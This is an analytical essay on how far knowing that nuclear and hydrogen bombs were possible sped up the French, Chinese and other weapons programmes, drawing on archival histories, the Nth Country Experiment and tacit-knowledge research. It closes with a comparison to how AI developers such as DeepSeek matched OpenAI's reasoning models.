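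Suppose that after the Valduc meeting the CEA's scientists put the chance that Carayol's design was right at 40 per cent. Suppose also that, if it was right, Cook's description would match it nine times out of ten, and if it was wrong, only once in twenty. The chance that the design is right, given a match, is then

0.4 × 0.9 / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.05) = 0.92

China's test could not have moved the 40 per cent, since it was equally likely to succeed whether Carayol or Dagens was right.

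Cook's message was useful in September 1967 because it confirmed an idea that Limeil had produced that spring but whose value the laboratory had not recognised. In 1966 Limeil had no matching idea to confirm. The message might still have started people thinking in the right direction, but it could not have settled anything.

### How much time the tip saved

Billaud estimates that outside confirmation saved the CEA one or two months. Carayol's design was already on the programme for 1968, and Billaud expects the first calculations would have shown it to be better than Dagens's. Without the confirmation, the CEA would have tested the principle at low power before trying a megaton. Instead, it went straight to full-scale devices. Canopus exploded over the Pacific on 24 August 1968, and Billaud's own device exploded two weeks later.

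This estimate may be too low. The same laboratory had left the design alone for more than five months, and Dagens's line of work had already continued after one disappointing test, in June 1967. CEA/DAM records that France held no nuclear tests in 1969, for lack of money, and the next tests that Billaud describes took place in May 1970. If extra caution had pushed the megaton test past the 1968 series, a delay of two months could have become one of twenty. The government might have found the money for tests in 1969 if the hydrogen bomb had still been unproven, but de Gaulle left office that spring and Pompidou succeeded him.

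## The Chinese fission and hydrogen bombs

China tested its first fission bomb on 16 October 1964, more than four years after France, and its first full-scale hydrogen bomb on 17 June 1967, fourteen months before France. It moved from one to the other faster than the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain or France. Soviet aid explains much of China's success with the fission bomb but less of its success with the hydrogen bomb, because the Soviet design that reached the Chinese physicists did not lead to a hydrogen bomb.

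### Ten years from the news to the decision

In August 1945 the Chinese Communists did not yet govern China, and Mao Zedong played down the atomic bomb. Four days after the bombing of Nagasaki he asked why Japan had not surrendered after two atomic bombs but did so once Soviet troops attacked, according to *China and weapons of mass destruction*, on Kris Yotam's wiki. A year later he called the bomb a paper tiger. In *Between Aid and Restriction*, a study based on Chinese and Russian archives, Shen and Xia (2012) think he wanted to stop his followers from being intimidated. Meanwhile, the party's secret service began recruiting overseas Chinese scientists who knew about rockets and nuclear energy. In early 1950 Stalin showed Mao a film of the first Soviet test and hinted at Soviet protection, but Mao left wanting a Chinese bomb.

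The decision followed a confrontation with the United States. In September 1954 China shelled Jinmen, an island held by the Nationalist government on Taiwan, and Washington threatened a nuclear attack. Space Daily's *60 Years Since Launch of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Program* reports that two of Mao's senior colleagues had recently watched a Soviet military exercise with nuclear weapons. In October Mao asked the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev for help with a bomb. Khrushchev replied that the Soviet Union already protected China, and offered a small research reactor instead. Chinese prospectors had also found uranium. On 15 January 1955 Mao told the party leadership that "we have been busy doing other things", and the leadership approved a weapons programme.

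Nobody at the meeting seems to have asked whether China could do it. Mao said that the country could succeed even without Soviet help. Two weeks later the premier, Zhou Enlai, told ministers that it was "not very hard to master atomic weapons". The leaders knew that three countries had built bombs by then, though they understood little of the physics. In the same speech Zhou admitted that when scientists had briefed them, the leaders could only recognise terms in documents. He then asked the minister of higher education whether he understood atomic energy, and the minister said no.

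In the earlier model, p was already close to 1, the American threat raised V, and the prospect of Soviet help lowered C. A bomb programme was so expensive for a country as poor as China that only near-certainty could have justified it, so China probably would not have decided to build a bomb without knowing that one was possible. But that knowledge had been available for nearly ten years, so it cannot explain the timing of the decision.

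### What the Soviet Union supplied

In April 1955 the Soviet Union agreed to build a research reactor and a cyclotron near Beijing. Chinese physicists also worked at a new joint institute at Dubna, near Moscow. In May 1957 a Soviet team arrived at the Institute of Physics in Beijing, which then had about 60 nuclear physicists. According to Shen and Xia, it had 6,000 when the team's head left two and a half years later.

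Military help came with an agreement of 15 October 1957, in which Moscow promised a teaching model of a fission bomb with blueprints, equipment for enriching uranium, and the uranium compound needed to start the plant. Shen and Xia think Khrushchev was repaying Mao for his support against rivals in the Soviet leadership that June. The Wilson Center's *The Secret Negotiations of N.S. Khrushchev and Mao Zedong, July-August 1958* dates Khrushchev's decision to the spring, which would be too early for that explanation, though he had needed Mao's support before.

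In 1958 a senior official in the Soviet atomic ministry told specialists leaving for China that "we should tell them how to do it". Three of them lectured on how a fission bomb works. Each could discuss only his own part of a 1951 design, and Moscow refused to share anything newer. But the Chinese could question people who had built bombs, and so acquire some tacit knowledge.

| | Supplied | Withheld or unfinished |
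|---|---|---|
| Research | Reactor, cyclotron, teaching | Equipment, from June 1960 |
| Uranium enrichment | Equipment for a plant at Lanzhou | The most advanced technology; installers left in July 1960 |
| Bomb design | Lectures on a 1951 bomb | Teaching model, blueprints, newer designs |
| Industry | 9 of 30 promised projects complete by September 1960 | The other 21, at various stages |

Khrushchev began to regret the agreement in 1958, when China shelled Jinmen again without consulting him. The Chinese were also slow to hand over an American missile that had landed unexploded on their territory, and when they did, a crucial part was missing. Soviet officials delayed delivery of the teaching model by asking for a special storeroom and then finding fault with its security, while the model sat under guard in sealed railway wagons. On 20 June 1959 Moscow wrote that it was suspending delivery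 to avoid disturbing test-ban talks with the West. The Chinese later named their first bomb 596, after the year and month of the letter. By 23 August 1960 every Soviet specialist in the nuclear industry had gone home, and most had taken their blueprints with them.

### How much of the pace was due to aid

Zhou responded in July 1959 with a plan to build the bomb in eight years, but China built it in a little over five. This could mean that China had already gained most of the benefit of Soviet help, or that it had needed that help less than either side thought.

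People with a stake in the matter have made very different claims about how much Soviet aid helped China. Soviet leaders and scientists said it had saved China at least 15 years, a figure that *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* rejects. The official Chinese history credits the country's own "single-handed efforts", an account that Ichikawa (2019) questions in *Reconsidering "Eternal Brotherhood"*. Shen and Xia conclude that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the Soviet agreements. John Lewis and Xue Litai wrote the standard Western history of the programme. According to the Publishers Weekly review of their book, *China Builds the Bomb*, they found the Soviet role critical at the start but credited the Chinese with most of the work. The last two judgements are compatible, since China could have done most of the work itself and still have needed Soviet help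 to test a bomb as early as 1964.

A rough calculation suggests that 15 years is too high. If China had achieved nothing between January 1955 and August 1960 without Soviet help, it would have lost about five and a half years, plus the extra time it would then have needed to manage without Soviet equipment and Soviet-trained staff. That extra time would have to be nearly ten years to bring the total to 15, but the Chinese needed only four years after the specialists left. A saving of three to eight years seems more reasonable, though no document establishes it.

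Most of the time saved probably came from plant and training. The Beijing weapons institute began work on a bomb in early 1960, after Moscow had withheld the model, and its theorists submitted a preliminary design in March 1963. The model would have made their work easier, but whether it would have brought the test forward depends on when the Lanzhou plant had made enough enriched uranium. In its 1959 letter, Moscow defended withholding the model by arguing that China would need at least two years to produce the material and had no use for design data until then.

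Knowing that a bomb was possible may have mattered more after the Soviet specialists left than before. A country attempting the first bomb might sensibly have stopped with 21 of 30 projects unfinished, but Chinese leaders cut other projects and carried on. Shen and Xia think that the withdrawal may even have strengthened Mao's determination. Fear of the United States and pride would also have pushed him to continue.

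### An early start on the hydrogen bomb

The main English-language account of the Chinese hydrogen bomb is *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb*, by the physicist Hui Zhang (2024), which draws on Chinese memoirs, biographies and blogs. His later technical history of the whole programme, *The Untold Story of China's Nuclear Weapon Development and Testing*, also uses new Chinese-language sources.

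Liu Jie, the minister in charge of the nuclear industry, began planning for a hydrogen bomb in 1960. He had asked the leader of the Soviet experts how it differed from a fission bomb and got no satisfactory answer. He concluded that Moscow would not share the method and that China would need a long time to find it, so he decided not to wait for the first fission test. The physicist Qian Sanqiang set up a separate group at his institute to avoid distracting the weapons designers. It started work in December 1960, and Yu Min, a theorist who became the central figure in the work, joined the following month. The group grew to nearly 40 people.

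A second group formed at the weapons institute in 1963, once the fission design was nearly finished. In January 1965, three months after the first fission test, the government merged the two. The figure of 32 months therefore measures how far the two programmes overlapped as well as how fast the physicists worked. The search looks quick or slow depending on where one starts counting:

| Counting from | Months to a two-stage design (November 1965) | Months to the full test (June 1967) |
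|---|---|---|
| First theory group, December 1960 | 59 | 78 |
| Order to plan for a hydrogen bomb, September 1963 | 26 | 45 |
| First fission test, October 1964 | 13 | 32 |
| Official target date set, February 1965 | 9 | 28 |

According to the first row, Chinese physicists took almost five years to find the idea, even though they knew from the start that other countries had found it.

### Reasoning from other countries' success

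The second group, led by Peng Huanwu, began with a model of the Soviet layered bomb that lacked some data. Zhang does not know how Peng obtained it. The 1957 agreement had promised China a bomb of this type, and Soviet experts had helped to design a plant for its fusion fuel in 1958. After about a year, Peng's group concluded that the layered bomb could not lead to a real hydrogen bomb. Soviet designers had abandoned the layered bomb for the two-stage bomb before the 1957 agreement, so China received a discarded idea from them, much as the Soviets had received the classical Super from Klaus Fuchs.

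The designers then got special permission to borrow every issue of the *New York Times* and *Pravda* since 1945 from the Beijing library, and searched them for clues. They found one sentence, in an American newspaper, which credited the hydrogen bomb to "Edward Teller's brilliant idea" without any description of the idea. At most, they could infer from it that the bomb required a new principle and not just a larger version of a known design.

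Zhou Guangzhao, deputy head of the theoretical division, reached the same conclusion from photographs. He brought a pile of magazines to a workshop and pointed out that foreign nuclear missiles were long cylinders, whereas a layered bomb was a large sphere. He argued that hydrogen bombs must work on a different principle from fission bombs. His inference was weak, because a long case can hold a round bomb, but his conclusion was correct.

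Other foreign material misled the Chinese. Relying on it, the ministry reported to the government in July 1965 that the breakthrough abroad "seems to have started from" tests of large layered devices. The ministry therefore proposed testing a small layered bomb in 1966 and a larger one in 1967, but only the Soviet Union had taken that route. The Chinese knew that other countries had succeeded, but not which of their steps had been necessary.

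Chinese planners also measured their schedule against foreign dates. In November 1964 Liu Jie told Zhou Enlai that a hydrogen bomb would take three to five years. Zhou thought five years was too long, and Mao thought even three was too slow. In February 1965 the ministry chose 1968 as the target, and Liu explained that this would make China the fastest country to go from a fission bomb to a hydrogen bomb. The plan called for a missile warhead of about one ton with a yield of one megaton. The planners had no design close to these figures, and presumably thought them realistic because other countries had such warheads.

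### A hundred days in Shanghai

In the first half of 1965 the merged team tested its two existing ideas. Simulations showed that Yu Min's own scheme, which was similar to the classical Super, would lose more energy than it produced, the same fault that American physicists had found in 1950. The other idea was the layered bomb, to which the team had returned despite Peng's conclusion. Adding weight raised the yield, but fusion still contributed too little. In July the leaders relaxed the target and accepted a bomb of up to eight tons that an aircraft could carry.

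In late September Yu Min and more than 50 colleagues went to Shanghai to use a computer to improve the large layered bomb. They designed a version that weighed eight tons and would yield 830 kilotons, but to reach a megaton they needed plutonium, which China would not have until 1968. Yu Min thought this work missed the main problem. While lecturing to younger colleagues on the layered bomb, he worked out why its fuel could never burn properly.

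One day a programmer mistakenly entered twenty times too much fusion fuel, and the computer predicted a yield of three megatons. People in the room shouted that they had "found a new world". Two of the researchers later recalled that the mistake showed them how much depended on the density of the fuel. Yu Min then considered how to compress the fuel and concluded that only the fission explosion could supply enough energy. He explained his idea to a colleague, Cai Shaohui, on a walk on 29 October. Calculations on 1 November supported it, and on 5 November he presented a two-stage design to the group. If these recollections are right, chance helped the researchers in Shanghai, as Bethe thought it had helped those at Los Alamos.

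The recollections call for some caution, because much of the detail comes from memoirs published decades later, including a volume of essays for Yu Min's eightieth birthday. Yu himself was more modest, calling the bomb a collective contribution and saying that he merely "did some useful work", according to Caixin Global's obituary, *China's 'Father of the H-Bomb' Dies at 93* (2019).

In early December a planning meeting made Yu Min's design the main line of work and kept the large layered bomb as a reserve. A small layered bomb, tested on 9 May 1966, yielded 220 kilotons. On 28 December the team tested the two-stage principle on a tower, holding the yield down to 122 kilotons to limit fallout. Many Chinese experts count this test as China's first hydrogen bomb, which would shorten the interval to 26 months. The bomb tested in June 1967 used the same principle and yielded 3.3 megatons.

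### Claims of outside help

Zhang writes that China built the hydrogen bomb "without foreign help". This is too strong by his own account, since the designers had a Soviet model and a fuel plant that Soviet experts had helped to design. But he presents no evidence that anyone gave them the two-stage idea.

Some writers think that Fuchs did. He moved to East Germany after his release from a British prison in 1959, and some accounts have Qian Sanqiang meeting him there that July. According to the history blog Frog in a Well, *The Nuclear Express*, the book that also proposed an unknown Soviet spy at Los Alamos, claims that Fuchs tutored the head of China's weapons programme. Danny Stillman, who co-wrote the book, ran technical intelligence at Los Alamos and visited secret Chinese weapons sites ten times, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *Inside China's dangerous nuclear game*. He could have heard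 the story from people who knew, or from people repeating a rumour.

If the meeting took place, it fits one part of the chronology. Qian's institute set up its hydrogen bomb group 17 months later, and Zhang accepts that Fuchs may have influenced Yu Min's first scheme. That scheme failed, as the classical Super had. Fuchs also knew of compression by radiation and could have mentioned it. But the Chinese physicists worked on other ideas until October 1965, so either they never heard of it or, like the Soviet physicists before them, they did not see its importance.

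Debris from foreign tests is a less likely source. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in the atmosphere in 1963, before most of the Chinese designers had turned to the hydrogen bomb, so fresh samples of a two-stage explosion were no longer available. Zhang describes how the Chinese analysed air samples from their own test in 1967 but mentions no work on samples from foreign tests. The team also spent months on the layered bomb in 1965, which is evidence against debris as the source, as similar work was in the Soviet case.

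### Priority, organisation and certainty

The hydrogen bomb had the highest political priority in China. The premier chaired the committee that oversaw it, with seven vice premiers and seven ministers as members. A deputy minister, Liu Xiyao, visited the theorists every week. But political priority alone does not produce a design, as de Gaulle learned when he demanded a hydrogen bomb from French physicists.

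The way the Chinese organised the work seems to have helped more with the idea itself. Yu Min had four years to study the physics before he had a deadline. The merger then gave him colleagues who had built a fission bomb and could turn a theory into a device. When he presented his idea, the people around him could judge it. Deng Jiaxian, the head of the theoretical division, flew to Shanghai as soon as he heard, and Liu Xiyao changed the whole programme within five weeks of the first briefing. Carayol's note got no such reception in France. Yu Min later said that without Liu's quick decision, the Cultural Revolution, which began in May 1966, might have prevented the breakthrough.

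Late in the programme, a mistaken belief about France brought China's full hydrogen bomb test forward by three and a half months. In January 1967 Peng Huanwu guessed that France would test a hydrogen bomb that year, though France was in fact far from ready. The Chinese moved their test from 1 October to 1 July, adopted "being ahead of France" as a slogan, and tested two weeks before the new date. The belief also kept the theoretical division working together while political quarrels were spreading through the country.

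The effect of knowing that a hydrogen bomb was possible is much harder to isolate. By the summer of 1965 the team had rejected one design and was losing hope in the other. Like the informed team in the earlier example, it kept looking, and nobody in Zhang's account suggests that the bomb might be impossible. But the team also had orders from Mao, a deadline and a weekly visit from a deputy minister, and that pressure might have kept the scientists looking even if they privately doubted that the bomb was possible. The two influences reinforced each other, because any scientist telling Mao that a hydrogen bomb could not be built would have had to explain why three other countries had one.

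## What the weapons cases have in common and where they differ

When France and China tested their first fission bombs, both knew that a hydrogen bomb was possible. China then took 32 months to build one, and France took 102. The United States did not have that knowledge after its first fission test and took 88 months.

| | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | France | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
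| Decision to build a fission bomb | September 1942 | August 1945 | September 1941 in principle, January 1947 formally | 1954 or 1956 | January 1955 |
| First fission test | July 1945 | August 1949 | October 1952 | February 1960 | October 1964 |
| First full two-stage test | November 1952 | November 1955 | November 1957 | August 1968 | June 1967 |
| Months between the two tests | 88 | 75 | 61 | 102 | 32 |
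| Months of that interval after the Mike test | 0 | 37 | 60 | 102 | 32 |
| Design information for the fission bomb | British calculations | Stolen plans | Memories of Los Alamos | Plutonium chemistry learned in the Allied project | Soviet lectures, training and equipment |
| Design information for the hydrogen bomb | None | Stolen plans for the classical Super | Hints from Los Alamos, debris | A British tip, 11 months before the test | A model of the Soviet layered bomb |

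The British and Chinese dates in the third row are for each country's first test above a megaton. Both countries had tested the two-stage principle at lower yield about six months earlier.

### Why the intervals give no figure for the time saved

Certainty that a bomb was possible was probably not the main influence on speed. China and France both had it for their whole intervals, but China was the fastest of the five countries and France was the slowest. Britain had it for all but four weeks of its interval and took almost twice as long as China.

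The interval also includes long periods when hardly anyone was working on a hydrogen bomb. Few Americans worked on one between 1946 and 1950, and France's 102 months include almost six years when the defence ministry refused to pay for the research. China's 32 months leave out early work, because a group of theorists started nearly four years before the first fission test.

One could still average the four followers and call the difference from the American figure the time saved. The answer depends heavily on which countries one includes and when one starts counting:

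| Counting from | United States, months | Average of followers, months | Apparent effect of certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fission test, all four followers | 88 | 68 | 20 months faster |
| First fission test, without China | 88 | 79 | 9 months faster |
| First fission test, without France | 88 | 56 | 32 months faster |
| Government's order for a hydrogen bomb, all four followers | 33 | 46 | 13 months slower |

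The last row counts from Truman's announcement for the United States, de Gaulle's demand of January 1966 for France and the planning order of September 1963 for China. With these starting dates, the followers look slower than the United States, which had no proof that the weapon was possible. The first row is weak evidence that having this proof sped the followers up, just as the last row is weak evidence that it slowed them down.

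A more elaborate calculation would run into the same difficulty. Suppose that

T = a − sP − bB − mM − dD

where T is the time taken, P is 1 for a country that has the proof and 0 for one that does not, and B, M and D measure its budget, its motive and its design information. The number we want is s, the time saved by proof. The equation has five unknowns (a, s, b, m and d) and there are five countries, so in general some set of values would fit the data exactly, whether or not the equation was right. With a fifth influence, such as the number of good theorists, there would be six unknowns and infinitely many sets would fit. And since P is 0 only for the United States, s would absorb anything else peculiar to that country, including its wealth.

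No government set out to build a bomb after 1945 without having heard of Hiroshima, so the right comparison doesn't exist. Wartime Germany had no proof that a bomb was possible, but it had no bomb programme either. The German physicists held at Farm Hall had nothing to build with when they heard about Hiroshima.

Comparing one country before and after a demonstration is somewhat better than comparing different countries, since its institutions and scientists stay much the same. Even so, too much else changed in August 1945 to isolate the effect of knowing that a bomb was possible. The change in Soviet work after the Bravo test of March 1954 is easier to interpret. The government had ordered a hydrogen bomb four years earlier and already feared the American one, so the main change that spring was in what the physicists knew.

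### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California came close to testing the question directly when it asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a fission bomb from published sources. The laboratory wanted to know whether a small country could do the same. The National Security Archive (2025) has published the surviving reports, from which censors removed nearly all the technical content.

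The physicists had to avoid classified information, but they could use the laboratory's computers for unclassified work. They communicated with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give anything away by facial expression. When they wanted to run an experiment, they described it and anonymous bomb designers calculated the result, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026). A small country would have had to run the experiment itself, perhaps several times.

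The laboratory expected the work to take a year, but it took three. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The team had a first complete design by the end of 1965 and a final one late in 1966, after about three person-years of work. The hypothetical test followed in April 1967. James Frank, an experienced Livermore designer, eventually told them that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as Hiroshima. The bomb would have been too big for a missile but would have fitted in an aircraft or a truck.

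The participants wrote that the wartime physicists at Los Alamos had more people and more experience, but that their own team had the advantage of "knowing that a bomb could be built". Dobson later called this their big advantage over Fermi and Teller. In the same passage of the report, they also mention the large literature on explosives, nuclear physics and reactors that had appeared since 1945. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these two advantages, because Livermore had no comparison team that doubted whether a bomb was possible and could not have found one by 1964.

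The Nth Country Experiment also provides little evidence about whether a government would persist with a weapons programme. The laboratory reappointed Dobson and Pipkorn when their first year ran out, whereas a government with doubts might have stopped paying.

They chose the plutonium design over the simpler uranium one partly because it had given greater yields in 1945, and partly because it was a more interesting problem. Two reviewers at the laboratory said this was a logical choice for a scientist, but that a small country's government might care more about quick results.

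Frank did not think that just any three physicists could have succeeded; these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also produced only a design. The report put the cost of a plutonium reactor and its processing plants at about $60 million, with several hundred staff and running costs of $10 million a year. Three person-years of design work is small by comparison, and the experiment is good evidence that the lack of a paper design did not hold up the fission programmes. The hydrogen bomb was different, because the participants saw "no way to design a credible thermonuclear explosive without testing".

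### Skills that documents do not convey

Nautilus concludes from the experiment that fissile material, not know-how, limits who can build a bomb. Frank was less sure, and told officials that most technical people would find understanding much harder to pass on than a set of blueprints.

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that tacit knowledge is so important to weapon design that later programmes partly had to reinvent the bomb, even when they set out to copy it. *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996) reprints the evidence, which begins with underestimates of the work in 1942, when Robert Oppenheimer thought that "three experienced men" and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems of the bomb. By 1945 Los Alamos had a technical staff of around 3,000. The physicists understood the basic physics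 in early 1943, and most of the extra people worked on engineering problems that nobody had foreseen.

The two sociologists also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of American weapons laboratories. One said a new designer needed five years to become useful. Another had tried to write a classified textbook on bomb design and given up because the subject was "too dynamic".

Their third body of evidence is the record of attempts to copy. Yuli Khariton had the stolen American plans when he asked for 70 people to staff the Soviet design laboratory, and officials wanted to know why he needed so many. He ended up needing many times that number. The British veterans of Los Alamos wrote a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating the American work. In 1944 British planners expected a postwar atomic research establishment to need fewer than 400 staff, but the programme had over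 5,000 by the start of 1952, more than 1,000 of them working on weapons. The British also twice changed the design they had meant to copy. American officials have said that China later gave Pakistan a proven design, and that Pakistan still needed several years to master it.

MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge three weaknesses in their case. Many of the designers they interviewed were defending nuclear testing against a ban, which gave them a reason to stress experience. First tests outside the United States all seem to have succeeded, which is surprising if design skills are so hard to acquire. And nearly every programme was producing its own plutonium or uranium while it designed the bomb, so a programme's total length does not show how long the design took. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore decline to say how long a bomb takes to design.

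*Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, by Dennis, reports that the new laboratory at Livermore had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, yet its first two tests, in 1953, failed. One explosion was too weak to knock over the tower that held the device. Livermore had deliberately tried something Los Alamos had not done, so the failures don't clearly show that a laboratory needs more than documents and the certainty that a weapon is possible. We don't know how a faithful copy of a Los Alamos design would have performed. Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a programme slower and more expensive but does not stop it.

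A country can acquire some of the skill by sending people abroad. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, finds that successful programmes almost never recruited foreigners for important work, but often sent their own first generation of scientists to foreign laboratories. In her example from Iran, engineers had plenty of documents on centrifuges but lost a number of machines before they traced the trouble to a simple mistake in how technicians handled the parts. Finding the mistake probably took them weeks.

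Tacit knowledge limits how much time an existence proof can save. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare learning that a bomb is possible to watching somebody ride a bicycle. Watching may stop a child from concluding after a few falls that riding is impossible, but it does not teach the child to ride. On this view, the Soviet and British engineers knew in August 1945 that the practical problems had solutions, but still had to solve most of them again.

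The two authors suspect that tacit knowledge matters less for the hydrogen bomb, partly because designers told them that its second stage was easier to calculate, and partly because three of the four countries that followed the United States got from fission bomb to hydrogen bomb faster than it had. The second reason again relies on the weak comparison of intervals. The first is more convincing, and it fits the Soviet, French and Chinese cases, in which the programmes were stuck because they lacked an idea and moved quickly to a test once they had accepted it.

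### Slower programmes after 1970

According to *Botching the Bomb* (Hymans, 2012), seven countries began dedicated weapon projects before 1970, and all seven succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that had begun since, three had succeeded by 2012, in about 17 years on average, six had failed, and Iran's project was unresolved. All ten knew from the start that a bomb was possible, and they had far more published science to draw on than the Soviet Union had in 1945. Hymans's book *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* criticises "proliferation determinism", the belief that getting the bomb is no longer very difficult and that more states will inevitably do so.

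He blames management. Weapon projects depend on large numbers of scientists and engineers who cooperate and use their own judgement, but rulers of states with weak civil services tend to bully them. His main example is Iraq in the 1980s, where Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took over the programme. In 1987 Kamel asked the head of the centrifuge team how long the first machine would take. The man thought it would take two years but said one because he was afraid, and Kamel gave him 45 days. The rotor cracked on its first run. After ten years and $1 billion, Iraq had produced no weapons-grade uranium. MacKenzie and Spinardi put more weight on Iraq's shortage of skilled people, but a shortage of skill and bad management would make each other worse.

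Hymans considers other explanations for the slowdown. He argues that controls under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became a serious obstacle only in the 1990s, at least 20 years after the slowdown began. Military attacks have a mixed record, and Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 pushed Saddam into a dedicated weapon project. Hymans also doesn't think that leaders simply lost interest, because in his view they do so when a programme is already going badly.

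The earlier cases only partly support Hymans. De Gaulle's demands and the dismissals that followed damaged trust at Limeil, but Stalin's scientists expected to be shot if they failed, and they finished in four years. Hymans replies, quoting David Holloway, that Soviet physicists kept their professional autonomy within the police state. Similarly, he thinks China's programme did well when the party kept Mao at a distance. The hydrogen bomb is hard to reconcile with this, because Mao wanted it sooner than his officials proposed and China built it faster than anyone else. Hymans admits that the quality of a state's institutions is difficult to measure, and there is a risk of calling management good because the bomb worked.

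Selection may also explain some of the slowdown. Most of the richer, better organised states that wanted a bomb had started before 1970, so the later group was weaker to begin with. China's 1964 test showed that a poor country could build a bomb, as MacKenzie and Spinardi point out, and this could have encouraged governments that were much less able to finish one. In that case existence proofs would have led to more attempts and lengthened the average programme without slowing any single one.

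Hymans's figures are therefore consistent with feasibility knowledge saving time, since a programme that took 17 years might have taken 25 without it, or never have started. But they show that the effect is small enough for other influences to outweigh it.

### Where the news made a difference

The cases are more informative about which parts of the work an existence proof affected than about how many months it saved. The evidence for an effect is best at the top of this table:

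| Part of the work | Best case for an effect | Main rival explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of the programme | Soviet Union, August 1945 | Fear of the United States, end of the war | Fairly strong |
| Choice of design | Soviet Union, spring 1954 | The search had already begun | Fairly strong that it helped, weak on how much |
| Decision to start | China, 1955; British hydrogen bomb, 1954 | Threat and prestige | Moderate |
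| Persistence after failure | Britain, 1957; China, 1965; France, 1966 | Political orders | Weak |
| Building and running the plants | None | – | Strong evidence of little effect |

The Soviet programme stayed small for years despite good intelligence, then became a national industry soon after Hiroshima. Fear and the end of the war both contributed, but fear alone had not been enough in 1942. MacKenzie and Spinardi also think that the German and Soviet governments were unconvinced until 1945 that a bomb justified spending on the American scale. The American case is the main reason for caution, because the United States committed to spending on that scale on the basis of calculations.

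Bravo helped Soviet physicists choose a design because they had already ruled out the alternatives. The Americans had pursued both uranium and plutonium, but once both kinds of bomb had worked in 1945, a follower could safely concentrate on one material. MacKenzie and Spinardi think this confidence helped the early Soviet project considerably. Strictly speaking, knowing that both materials worked was design information, because the Smyth Report had disclosed the two routes.

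A demonstration could also mislead. The Soviet layered bomb of 1953 drew British designers towards a type that the Soviets were about to abandon, and in 1965 it drew Chinese designers towards the same type. Cook's hint about which of their designs was right helped the French more than 15 years of knowing that a working design was possible.

France and China waited nine or ten years after Hiroshima before deciding to start, so the news that a bomb was possible cannot have been sufficient. It may well have been necessary for countries that could not risk failure. They needed to know whether a country like theirs could build a bomb, and the American success did not settle this. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, many people in postwar France thought the task too ambitious for anyone but a superpower, until the British test of 1952 undermined that belief. The French government made its first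 commitment two years later. But the French also had colonial wars and then Suez to think about, and the effect of the British example is hard to date more exactly.

Norbert Wiener's argument would lead one to expect that knowing a weapon was possible mainly helped designers persist, but this effect has the weakest support. British, French and Chinese designers all kept going after disappointing results, and none of them seems to have suggested that a hydrogen bomb was impossible. But they all had orders from the top, which may also explain their persistence. The Americans kept going in 1950 without any proof that a hydrogen bomb was possible, after calculations that Bethe thought would have made almost anyone else give up. Stronger evidence would be a record of a programme that nearly stopped but continued because somebody pointed to a foreign test. The closest is Goncharov's account of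 the discouraged Soviet theorists in early 1954, which he wrote four decades later.

Even governments that knew a bomb was possible clearly had to wait for their plants to produce the fissile material. Soon after the war Britain had the ore, the design and complete certainty that a bomb would work, but it had no bomb to test until 1952. The Soviet Union had its stolen design years before it had enough plutonium. Being sure of success could let a government begin construction sooner, or build one kind of plant instead of two.

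## Existence proofs in AI: how quickly capabilities were matched, and why

AI developers have matched one another's demonstrations within months, and in one case within about three weeks. The fastest country to follow the first American hydrogen bomb took three years. A gap of weeks suggests that the existence proof had a very strong effect, but checking this requires knowing what the follower already believed, what it learned from the demonstration, and what other help it had.

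The systems in question are large language models. Each consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which developers adjust by training the model to predict text. Training requires thousands of specialised chips. Some developers keep the weights private and let customers use the model over the internet. Others release what are called open-weight models, publishing the weights so that anyone can download and run them.

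### GPT-2

In February 2019 the American company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text. OpenAI feared misuse and held back the full version until November, but it published a paper on how the model worked. Rivals therefore had design information as well as proof that such a model was possible.

Miles Brundage, who worked at OpenAI on the release of GPT-2, writes in *The Real Lesson of DeepSeek's R1* that other companies matched each of OpenAI's advances within a few years at most, and typically within months. They used broadly similar methods and usually spent much less, because they could draw on techniques that researchers around the world had published. He attributes most of the speed to open publication and a simple recipe. He does not say how much the rivals gained just from seeing that the recipe worked.

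### From o1-preview to R1

OpenAI revealed much less about its next big advance. In September 2024 it released o1-preview, a reasoning model. Before answering, such a model writes a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, in which it can check its work and try another approach. OpenAI did not publish the training method and hid the full chain of thought from users. Four months later, in January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, and a paper on its training method.

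OpenAI had revealed a little design information. Its graphs, as Brundage describes them, showed the model improving with more computing power, both during training and while answering. A rival could infer that OpenAI had found a kind of training worth scaling up, and that long answers were part of it.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, explain what DeepSeek did. They began with V3-Base, a model that had learned only to predict text, and trained it by reinforcement learning, which means rewarding a model for good results. At each step of the training they took 32 problems with known answers and had the model attempt each one 16 times. A program checked the attempts by comparing mathematical answers with the correct ones or by running computer code against tests. Each attempt then received a score relative to the other attempts at the same problem:

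A = (r − m) / s

Here r is the attempt's reward, m is the average reward of the 16 attempts, and s is the standard deviation of those rewards, a measure of how much they vary. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. Then m is 0.25 and s is about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The training makes the model more likely to produce text like the high-scoring attempts, without anyone showing it how to reason. After 10,400 steps, the model's accuracy on a demanding American mathematics competition had risen from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

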